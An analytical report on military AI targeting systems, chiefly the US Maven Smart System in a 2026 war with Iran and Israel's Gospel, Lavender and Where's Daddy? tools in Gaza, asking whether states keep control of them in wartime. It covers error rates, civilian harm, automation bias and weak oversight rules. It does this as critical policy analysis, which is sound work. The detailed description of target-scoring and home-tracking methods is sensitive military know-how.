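# National AI Targeting Systems and Whether States Can Control Them in Wartime

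## What an AI targeting system is and what it means to control one

An AI targeting pipeline is the chain of software and people that turns sensor data into a military target and then into a strike. Satellites, drones, radars and intercepted phone traffic supply the data. Software sorts it and proposes places or people to attack, and officers approve or reject the proposals. After the strike, analysts use more software to judge the damage. Armies have used computers to support decisions since the 1970s, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026). The early programs followed decision trees that specialists wrote by hand, while newer ones learn patterns from large sets of examples. The newer programs can handle far more data, but their makers find it harder to predict where they will go wrong.

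Several armies already fight with such software. The United States struck more than 2,000 targets in the first week of its 2026 war with Iran, 1,000 of them within 24 hours, and used AI tools to manage the data, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, compares the American Maven Smart System with Ukraine's Delta and Russia's Svod, which is still being built. Israel and China also have programmes. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey et al., 2025) cites an estimate that world military spending on AI doubled to $9.2 billion between 2022 and 2023, and a forecast that it will reach $38.8 billion by 2028.

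### Three claims

A common worry is that rival states will build these systems at the same time, that the rivalry will push each state to drop its safeguards, and that each will lose control of its system in war. Any one of these three claims could be false while the others are true.

Parallel development is the claim that each state builds its own system under its own legal, technical and political constraints. Separate origins would support this claim, as would national rules that visibly change how a system works. There is some evidence of both. Delta grew from a digital map that Ukrainian volunteers drew in 2016, while the Pentagon started from a concept for connecting all the military services, and Chinese law compels companies to cooperate with the state's security organs. Shared suppliers would count against the claim, as would rules that differ on paper while practice stays the same.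 Palantir, the American company behind Maven, has also supplied Ukraine, so the evidence is already mixed.

The claim that competition weakens restraint is harder to test, because governments can cite a rival to justify what they wanted to do anyway. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on AI in defence and intelligence, President Trump complained that competitors deploy military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". The order also blames delay on the "undue bureaucracy" of earlier administrations, and demands testing and accountability along with speed. A government removing a particular check because a rival had moved ahead would be better evidence for the claim, while a state keeping a burdensome check after its rival dropped one would be evidence against it. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*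 (Amoussou, 2026) reports, citing documents seen by Bloomberg, that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to give AI a larger role in designating targets. This revision could be evidence for the claim, but its timing fits the war with Iran at least as well as a race with China. Formal race models can show that the mechanism is plausible, but not that it has operated.

The last claim is that war weakens the checks that keep a system under its own state's control. The strongest evidence for this would be a check that works in peacetime but shrinks or fails in combat. Wrong strikes alone would not be enough, since armies without AI also bomb the wrong buildings. Evidence against the claim would be checks that catch errors at wartime volume, or a lower rate of misidentified targets than people achieve unaided. Mishra and colleagues think AI could plausibly lower that rate,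 and describe systems that look for passing civilians or for the symbols on humanitarian sites and pause an attack when they find them. Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) argues that human judgment stayed central to targeting in Iran. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 were less confident, and warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

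### One invented target

*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a story by Airwars, a watchdog that records civilian harm, follows a fictional man through such a pipeline ("kill chain" is the military term for the steps from finding a target to hitting it). Airwars wrote it as a warning, and nearly every choice in it goes badly. It shows how errors can pass from one step to the next but doesn't measure how often this happens.

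Two neighbouring countries are at war, and the army of one is watching a town in the other. Its targeting pipeline begins with data collection. Software logs satellite images, phone records, social media posts and footage from hacked street cameras, while people choose what to watch and label some of the results. If someone mislabels a building or fails to update an old entry, the error carries through to every later step.

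The next step is detection, in which a program compares satellite images over time to find changes. In a month it flags twelve sites, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. The army sets up a virtual fence around the centre that logs any phone crossing it, and an analyst watches for alerts. A change at the site is not in itself a sign of hostility, but everyone who visits the building is now a potential suspect.

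Identification starts when a phone enters the fenced area and sends a text, which software translates. The analyst does not speak the dialect, and the duty translator is away. The words "launching soon" set off an emergency protocol, though they could refer to a shop opening as well as a rocket. Registration data ties the phone to Christo, aged 30. Another program scores residents from one to ten on how likely they are to belong to the opposing army, and it classes anyone at seven or above as a member. Christo scores seven. The evidence includes two Facebook posts, six calls to soldiers in two weeks, three trips near a base, and online contacts of whom 20 to 30 per cent are soldiers. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips part of it and confirms the identification.

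A single innocent fact, such as having a brother in the army, could explain all the calls, contacts and trips, but the score counts them as separate signs. Target vetting, a review of whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate and current, is meant to catch this error. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes a 230-page US military manual on target development, which warns that careless work can have "negative strategic repercussions".

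At the selection step, software helps match what the army knows with what it could hit. A drone arrives over the centre. Its vision program labels the cargo as crates and four people as military-aged males, based on their size and gait. The analyst concludes that the cargo is probably weapons and urges a strike before the trucks leave. The footage looks to the analyst like independent confirmation, but the drone is there only because of the earlier score. The men would also look much the same if they were loading food.

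A commander decides whether to approve, often with a lawyer's advice. Software can draft the summary and estimate how many civilians are nearby. Summaries tend to leave out doubts, so the commander reads that Christo is an active member of the opposing army and may never learn that the translator was absent or that some evidence went unread.

If the commander approves the strike, a person releases the weapon, software steers it, and the person may be able to abort. Some weapons carry terminal guidance, onboard software that steers the last part of the flight with or without a radio link. This software can introduce a new error by locking on to the wrong truck. It cannot correct an earlier one, so if the wrong building was approved as the target, an accurate weapon will still hit that building.

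The last step is assessment, in which a program compares images from before and after the strike, and an analyst records what it destroyed and whom it killed. The analyst cannot identify the people under a collapsed roof from a picture of it. If the vision program wrongly labelled four people as fighters and the analyst records their deaths that way, the mistake is stored in the database as a success, and developers may later train the next version on it.

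### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the "loop"

Most of the software in Christo's case is decision-support software, which finds, ranks or recommends targets and leaves the decision to strike to a person. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that states have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, and that the American categories depend on the operator's role and very little on how advanced the technology is.

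Wood and colleagues argue that decision-support systems and autonomous weapons fail in different ways. With decision support, people may hand over their judgment to the system, and this risk is most serious when the system nominates targets rather than only processing intelligence. With autonomous weapons, the main worry is reliability. Wood and colleagues give the example of the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile whose makers trained its targeting software on more than 800,000 image frames. That number alone does not establish how many kinds of weather, camouflage and civilian traffic the images cover.

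People often describe the human role by its place relative to a "loop" of decisions:

- A person is *in* the loop when the system cannot attack until that person acts.
- A person is *on* the loop when the system can attack by itself while someone supervises and can override it.
- A person is *out of* the loop when nobody supervises or can step in after activation.

The first two arrangements roughly match the Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" weapons, as described in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The Pentagon counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous, according to the definition quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), so an "autonomous" weapon in American usage may still have a person watching it who can override it.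 The original American policy of 2012 did not require a human in the loop, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that the phrase does not appear in it. The standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In June 2026 the White House ordered an update of the policy within 90 days, and Small Wars Journal (2026) said the update might loosen that standard for lower-risk uses.

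The CSIS paper *Defining Autonomy* argues that the update should cover software as well as munitions. It would classify a program that fuses sensor feeds, picks a target and assigns a drone to it as an autonomous weapon if the program can do so without an operator. This extension is sensible, but it would not cover Christo's case, because a person was in the loop at every stage and the definition depends on whether someone acts, however little that person knows.

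### The rules an attack must meet

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies no matter what tools an army uses. Its basic rules on attacks appear in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions and, as customary law, also bind states that have not joined the protocol.

Distinction means that attackers must tell fighters and military objects apart from civilians and civilian objects, and may aim only at fighters and military objects. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. In case of doubt, a person counts as a civilian. A score of seven out of ten leaves doubt, but under the threshold in the Airwars story, a person with that score counts as a member of an armed group.

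The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Software can estimate how many people are in a building, but the law provides no formula for weighing harm to them against the advantage of destroying a truckload of rockets. Somebody has to make that judgment and answer for it.

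Precautions are the duties to do everything feasible to verify a target, to choose weapons and timing that limit civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes clear that the target is not a military one. What these duties require depends largely on what is "feasible", which means practicable in the circumstances. A three-minute review may be all that is feasible when rockets are about to be launched, but such a short review is much harder to defend if the army's own procedure created the deadline.

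### Four parts of control, and how war strains them

Control here means a state's ability to make a system act as its commanders intend and the law requires, to notice when it does not, and to stop it. The White House uses a narrower term in its memorandum, "controllability", for the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. An army could meet that standard and still approve the strike on Christo, because the system did not malfunction.

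Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires a working cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening, and the power to set and reset the goals. Applied to targeting, their account implies that a state needs correct information, real human judgment, the ability to stop or recall an attack, and authority over the software.

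The enemy degrades a targeting system's information by jamming sensors, building decoys and planting false messages. A passable imitation can fool a program that has learned what a rocket truck looks like. Information also goes out of date as people move and buildings change use, and a target list that grows by hundreds a day leaves less time to recheck older entries. Political pressure for results further discourages rechecking, because it mostly makes the list shorter.

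Real human judgment needs time, evidence and permission to refuse. The Cove, an Australian Army site, reports that 42 states called in September 2025 for "meaningful human control", which requires that a person be able to judge an attack, not just formally approve it. NATO speaks of "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Both standards are difficult to meet when a military must review many targets quickly. A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds, but that is not how long each target was reviewed, because planners prepare many targets before a war and teams work in parallel. Minutes of review per target would be a more useful measure. Haste also increases automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which psychologists have studied in experiments. Analysts also have little reason to slow a campaign when their superiors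 praise its speed.

An operator can stop or recall a weapon only while the link to it works, and jamming cuts that link. Under the Pentagon's 2012 policy, semi-autonomous weapons aboard unmanned platforms that lost contact could not choose targets that no operator had selected. Wood and colleagues describe "last mile" autonomy, which is designed to complete the mission after the link fails. Such a weapon may still be following a human choice of target, but nobody can call it off if a school bus pulls up beside the target. Even with a perfect link, one supervisor can follow only so many weapons at once, and at high speed the chance to abort may last only a few seconds.

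Authority over the software means that the state decides what the system may do, when it changes and who can switch it off. Many armies rent the software from companies. The White House memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Enemies can also threaten the state's authority through cyberattacks or by tampering with suppliers. Both risks are more serious in war, because an army in mid-campaign cannot easily replace a system it distrusts, and a government in a hurry may press a supplier to remove limits that engineers put there for good reason. Chin and colleagues add that control always depends on who holds it and at what level. A defence ministry that can order a new model into service overnight has firm authority over its software, but the analyst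 who comes on shift the next morning may not know how the new model's scores compare with the old one's.

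## The United States: the Maven Smart System and the 2026 war with Iran

The United States used the Maven Smart System in its 2026 war with Iran. This map-based program from Palantir gathers intelligence, marks possible targets and lets users order strikes. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because its drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. Analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days searching the footage for small anomalies, according to the *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave to Congress in May. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites a 2022 estimate by the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

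Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over soon after. The first models were in use in Iraq, Syria and Somalia from December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, cited in Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), a study for Airwars. After Russia's invasion in 2022, Ukraine received a basic version of Maven to help it identify Russian vehicles, people and buildings. An American commander called the war in Ukraine "our laboratory", according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

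Project Maven is the wider programme, which includes the models that detect objects in images. The Maven Smart System is the platform on which users see those detections beside other intelligence. From 2022, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery, built the vision models, while Stanley's office paid for the platform's licences and managed its text functions. In March 2026, with the war under way and American forces already relying on the platform in combat, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that it move entirely to Stanley's office and become a program of record, a formally approved programme with its own place in the budget. Feinberg wrote in the memo that this would bring rigorous testing standards and clear lines of accountability, Bloomberg (2026) reported.

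The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025. The Pentagon has requested $2.3 billion for 2027 for Maven and a companion system, the Joint Fires Network. Feinberg wants Maven at the centre of the Pentagon's plan to connect sensors and weapons across all the services. But in April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that this plan still lacked a guiding framework. *Defining Autonomy*, also from CSIS, points out that the Army, Navy and Air Force are each building their own integration software on top of Maven or beside it.

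### What the software does and where a person approves

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into its version of Maven in 2024. These can include drone video, several kinds of radar, intercepted communications and written documents. Before Maven, analysts consulted separate systems and sometimes worked from printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, recalled that his people spent 97 per cent of their time assembling data and 3 per cent analysing it.

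Computer-vision models, trained on images of the things the military is looking for, first sort through satellite pictures and live drone feeds. When a model finds a match, the platform draws a yellow box around it, and an analyst accepts or rejects the label. CSIS reports that in the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user can select one of these detections as a target and compare the distance, fuel and time to strike for the aircraft or other weapons that could reach it. A recommendation algorithm ranks the options. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same interface.

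Maven later added large language models. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's model Claude to classified networks, and Claude supplied Maven's language functions until a dispute over its terms of use led the Pentagon to seek other suppliers. Users can question the system in ordinary English and ask it to propose courses of action. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief, told Manson that language models can also process thousands of detections from the vision models, find patterns across time and help analysts interpret what an enemy intends. An unnamed official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

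The language model's output is harder to check than the image-recognition model's. An analyst can check a yellow box by looking at the picture. But if the language model makes a statement about enemy intentions based on thousands of detections, the analyst would have to go back through those detections to check it, which is the work the model was supposed to save.

So people confirm the label, choose the target and weapon, and order the strike, but that doesn't establish how much thought they give each decision. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the geospatial agency, said in 2025 that Maven could accept or reject 1,000 possible targets an hour, according to Airwars. If each review took three minutes, the time the analyst had in the Airwars story, 1,000 reviews an hour would require 50 analysts working without a break. Whitworth's figure describes the system's capacity, not how many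 analysts check its output or how long they spend on it.

### The scale of the Iran campaign

Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to a count by Stanley that Harper (2026) reported from a September conference in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. That is about 342 targets a day, or one every four minutes. On the first day, they struck more than 1,000, roughly three times the average. CSIS describes that total as ten times what was possible before the platform existed.

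James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defence, said at the same conference that the number of Maven users had grown from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September. These figures are hard to reconcile with Stanley's statement to Congress in May, which reported a fourfold increase in users during the war but gave the total as "over 50 thousand", about the same as Mazol's January figure. Stanley didn't define the fourfold figure, which may refer to one region or to people logged on at once. Stanley also said that Maven cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" and, a page later, that it cut the time needed to coordinate targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours. Both could be true if they refer to different steps. Without definitions, the numbers establish only that the system became much faster and more widely used.

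Counts of targets struck also omit the information that matters most for control: how many of the targets Maven found first, how many proposals analysts rejected, and how often the target was what the commander believed it to be. The campaign included the strike on a school in Minab, where a wrong target passed the checks.

### How accurate the models are

According to the Pentagon's older figures, the detection models were correct about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Airwars reports that accuracy could fall below 30 per cent in desert terrain such as western Iraq, where weather can change the landscape abruptly, and that snow, dense foliage and decoys also hindered the models. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that Manson's book gives a similar figure for the first generation of models in unfamiliar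 terrain, and adds that accuracy was at times below 10 per cent.

All these figures describe earlier versions of the models, so they are a poor guide to the software of 2026. More current figures are hard to find. CSIS writes that by all accounts the system has improved dramatically since 2024, but gives no error rate. Stanley told Congress that AI can search large datasets faster "and often more accurately" than any analyst alone, but also gave no figure.

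Even a good accuracy figure would need careful reading, because it can obscure whether a model's errors are missed objects or false alarms. Suppose a model scans 10,000 vehicles, 100 of which are rocket launchers. It finds 90 of the launchers and wrongly flags 1% of the other vehicles. The analyst then sees 90 launchers and 99 ordinary vehicles, all in yellow boxes, so whether the model is safe to use depends almost entirely on the analyst's ability to tell them apart.

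A correct detection can also lead to a wrong strike. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat, who lost an arm, later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends, who both died, had been driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected the claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is right, Maven detected the vehicle correctly and the mistake was about who was in it. A test of detection accuracy would not have counted that mistake.

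The US military may not keep the records needed to calculate the error rate of AI-assisted strikes. On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's technology chief told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped to identify targets. The Pentagon later acknowledged that it had unintentionally killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had contributed to the error, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had been used, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the technology chief had described. Unless the military knows which strikes used AI, it cannot compare the AI's mistakes with those of its analysts. In 2025 the geospatial agency began attaching a standard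 notice to AI-generated intelligence products, which could help if the notice stays with the target through to the strike record.

### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Airwars has tried to answer the question from outside. Its November 2026 study, published jointly with The Intercept, compares alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived at the Baledogle airbase in December 2017 with those in the two years after. Airwars has tracked such strikes since 2007 and records the minimum number of civilians killed. Bot Mutiny gives the study's counts, from which the deaths per strike can be calculated.

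| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths tripled, mostly because there were 2.4 times as many strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third. A system that finds targets faster could well produce more strikes, but so could looser rules, and the rules changed in the same year. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a requirement of near certainty before a strike. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military made more use of contractors. The rules changed nine months before Maven, so the "before" period includes strikes under the looser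 rules, and the "after" period falls entirely after the change. Comparing the two periods therefore cannot separate the effect of the software from the effect of the policy.

The counts are also uncertain. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that because several states fight in Somalia, broad criteria like those of Airwars risk attributing other forces' strikes to the United States. Official figures are no more reliable, because under relaxed targeting standards the military may count more dead civilians as combatants, experts told The Intercept in 2020.

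Shabibi (2026) concludes in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and acknowledges that other factors contributed to the rise in civilian deaths. The data support that conclusion, but they don't show that the software caused the deaths, as the headline suggests. They also concern the first models, which are now nine years old. The Pentagon could largely settle the matter by disclosing which strikes used AI.

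### The case that Maven improves decisions

Stanley argues that the old way of working caused errors, because tired people miss things, and an analyst who switches between eight disconnected screens will miss more. Maven's engineers sat with military units to study how they worked, and designed the platform around the decisions people have to make. Stanley says the software strengthens human judgment and doesn't replace it. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that the system is critical to protecting civilians in war.

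Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* reports that commanders who used to wait hours for new satellite images now see them within minutes, with possible targets already marked. One common cause of wrong strikes is that a building has changed use since someone last looked, and newer images should make such mistakes rarer. The map that shows the target can also show nearby civilians and friendly forces, information an officer might previously have had to request from another office. If analysts really did spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data, software that gathers it for them could free many hours for checking.

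It is unclear whether the military uses the hours Maven saves to examine targets more carefully. The best public measure of Maven's benefits comes from exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. A targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the cell used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a cell that had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in American history. Most of the gain was a smaller staff, with no sign that each target received longer scrutiny. In the war with Iran, the gain that U.S. officials advertise is the number of targets. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", because people still validate the labels, but it cites no measurement of their judgment. The Pentagon could strengthen its case considerably by publishing how long analysts spend on each target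 and what share of the proposals they reject.

Stanley responds to this kind of caution by claiming that familiar methods are now "the most risky course of action". That may be true in a war against an equal, but it is less obvious in a campaign where the United States set the pace.

### Directive 3000.09 and why Maven largely escapes it

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and last revised in January 2023. The directive does not ban any weapons. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the revision, said that the directive sets requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, and called the revision "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The revision lengthened the text from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles, a flowchart of the decisions officials must work through and a working group to oversee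 the process, but no major new limits.

The United States deliberately keeps vague the directive's central standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", on the grounds that the right level depends on the setting. The people who authorise and operate the weapons must also follow the law of war, safety rules and military doctrine. Any autonomous weapon the Pentagon wants to develop must pass a review by senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, unless it qualifies for an exemption. The deputy secretary can waive this review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need, so the directive allows one of its main checks to lapse in wartime.

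Maven mostly falls outside these requirements because the senior review is for weapons that can choose and attack targets on their own. Maven proposes targets and a person orders the strike, so in the directive's terms the operator has selected the target, however much the software influenced the choice. The original version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), likewise covers weapon systems, including guided munitions that can independently select targets, and excludes unarmed drones and autonomous systems for cyber operations. A program that proposes 1,000 buildings to a tired officer therefore does not trigger the senior review, which was designed for weapons such as a missile that picks out a tank by itself.

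The White House order of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year after that. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, describes the order as a sweeping revision of the previous administration's guardrails on military AI. The order set off a dispute over definitions. The CSIS proposal to extend the directive to targeting software would bring a more automated version of Maven under the senior review. Just Security favours a smaller change and is mainly concerned with the category of semi-autonomous weapons, which may attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

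It is unclear how specific a group must be. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, they may be either carrying out the operator's choice or selecting targets themselves. Under a loose reading, a weapon could avoid the senior review while making most of the decisions the review was meant to examine. This gap is arguably more urgent than the one CSIS describes, because it concerns weapons that can already fire after the operator has stopped watching.

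The 90 days ran out on 3 September 2026. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December, which leaves the 2023 version as the public standard. Congress has been working on its own rules. In June, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force, as described in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

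### The AI strategy, computing power and a new command

The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy, released on 12 January 2026, aims to spread Maven's way of working to the whole department. Small teams run fast projects with commercial technology, and the Pentagon tests the results with units in the field. Stanley listed seven such projects in May. Swarm Forge is developing semi-autonomous drone swarms, and Ender's Foundry simulates battles to improve how people and machines work together. GenAI.mil gives staff access to commercial language models. It had 1.2 million users by May, about 30,000 of whom had received training. A policy from the same period requires suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

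Computing power limits how fast the Pentagon can do this. Mazol called it one of the department's biggest challenges, because the department cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre. It hopes to address the problem with a programme called AI Arsenal, for which it was still seeking money from Congress in September. The plan has three tiers. National centres of 100 megawatts or more would train the largest models on classified data. Regional centres of 10 megawatts or more would adapt models to local conditions, for instance by teaching them the dialects heard in intercepted calls. Portable units of up to one megawatt would travel with the troops and work without any network connection. Stanley also told Congress that Iranian drones and missiles had struck commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the war, which makes dispersed computing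 look prudent.

The regional centres could correct some of Maven's known weaknesses, since a model adapted to the local desert should make fewer mistakes there. The portable units would let commanders keep using their software when the enemy jams a link, but a unit cannot receive a corrected model or an updated list of protected sites while it is cut off.

The Pentagon is also building an organisation for autonomous weapons. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put the purchase of unmanned systems under a single manager in July 2026. In September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. The existing Defense Autonomous Warfare Group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the Pentagon requested roughly $54 billion for it for 2027.

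*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets the timetable. The Pentagon is to discuss the necessary powers with Congress by the end of December, send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly working by 1 October 2027. The memo describes the mission as building unmanned forces quickly, cheaply and in large numbers. The passage Vincent quotes does not mention testing or human judgment, although the command's weapons would still have to comply with whatever version of Directive 3000.09 is then in force.

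A new unified command must be authorised by law, which gives Congress an opportunity to attach conditions. If Congress refuses or delays, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo. Congress would then have to rely mainly on the budget to impose limits.

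## Israel: computer-generated target lists in Gaza

The Israeli military wrote much of its own targeting software. Unit 8200, its signals intelligence division, debated hiring Palantir but decided to build its own tools, according to a December 2024 Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald. This supports the claim of parallel development, although the military also relied on foreign cloud services, some of which Microsoft later withdrew. Yossi Sariel, who took command of the unit in 2021, had written a book under a pen name about using AI to remove the "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets.

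On 7 October 2023, militants led by Hamas killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took roughly 250 hostages. Israel responded with an air campaign in Gaza that within days used up much of the military's "target bank", its database of vetted targets. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, describes intelligence officers under intense pressure to find more targets. The programs they relied on included the Gospel, which proposed buildings to strike; Lavender, which scored people as possible targets; and Where's Daddy?, which signalled when a listed person came home.

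### The Gospel

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) draws on intercepted communications, satellite and drone images, and social networks. It combines the results of hundreds of smaller programs. One of these learned to recognise a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging around buried rockets, and searched thousands of satellite photographs for it. A former officer told the Post that such tools cut a week of work to 30 minutes.

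The output is a list of coordinates for tunnels, rocket launchers and other structures. The Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine reported in *‘A mass assassination factory’* that the list also includes the family homes of suspected militants. Human Rights Watch (2024) reports that it includes "power targets", civilian buildings that the military attacks to shock the population into putting pressure on Hamas.

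An analyst then vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the target bank. Before the war, analysts needed at least two independent sources for a target, and a military lawyer reviewed it. A former intelligence officer told +972 Magazine that in wartime a person still looked at every target but did not need to spend long on it. Analysts could open the evidence behind a prediction, but senior commanders received reports that did not distinguish an algorithm's findings from those of a human source.

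Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the military used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the new system produced 100 a day. By 10 November 2023, the military had attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, or about 429 a day. In the 2014 war it attacked between 5,266 and 6,231 in 51 days, at most 122 a day. The 2023 rate is also higher than the American average in Iran, about 342 a day. The Israeli totals include targets that people found without the Gospel.

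### Lavender

Lavender scores almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It uses surveillance data on most of the territory's 2.3 million people. Signs that can raise a score include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or changing phones and addresses often.

In a 2023 presentation, Unit 8200's head of AI described a tool that uses positive-unlabelled learning. Human Rights Watch believes the tool is Lavender or a closely related system. Developers give the program records of known militants, along with records of the general population that nobody has sorted into militants and civilians. The program identifies features that the known militants share, then scores everyone else by how closely they match. Because the data includes no confirmed civilians, the program may not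 reliably distinguish a militant from a policeman who calls the same people.

A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the training examples of "Hamas operatives" included civil defence workers, according to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024). This makes the program more likely to give high scores to other people with similar jobs and contacts.

Officers set the score at which a person counts as a potential target. An analyst was then supposed to find two pieces of evidence from human sources to support the score. Two people told the Washington Post that the military cut the requirement to one at the start of the war, and a soldier said that some poorly trained troops attacked people without any corroboration.

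### Where's Daddy?

Officers enter a list of names into Where's Daddy?, which tracks the phones associated with those names. When a phone appears to enter its owner's family home, the software alerts a targeting officer, who marks the house for bombing. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function but could not confirm other technical details.

Kingsley describes a similar method with more human checking. Software compared a phone's location with its owner's address and flagged the owner's calls. Arabic-speaking soldiers then listened to the calls to work out whether they had found a militant. Some units accepted a person as a militant only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas.

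Home tracking can fail even when Lavender has identified a real militant, because phones change hands. An officer whom +972 calls B. said that people often gave a phone to a son or brother, who then died in the strike. An alert can also go out of date. In November 2023 the air force tried to kill a money changer seven hours after officers had last checked his location. He had left, and the bomb killed two women.

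### Four figures from the +972 investigation

+972's April 2024 investigation is based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers who had worked with these systems during the war. Some of its best-known figures are better supported than others.

| Claim | Source within the investigation | Later reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked about 37,000 people | Four of the six officers | Neither the Times nor the Post gives a count |
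| About 10% of them were errors | Officers describing an internal check of several hundred names | Neither paper reports another check |
| Officers spent about 20 seconds on each person | B. alone | The Post gives 3 minutes to 5 hours for vetting targets |
| Up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths allowed per junior militant | Two officers, who gave different limits | The Times found an order allowing up to 20 per strike |

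At a 10 per cent error rate, Lavender wrongly marked an estimated 3,700 of the 37,000 people on its list. The number who died as a result is unknown because the military has not published how many people on the list it attacked.

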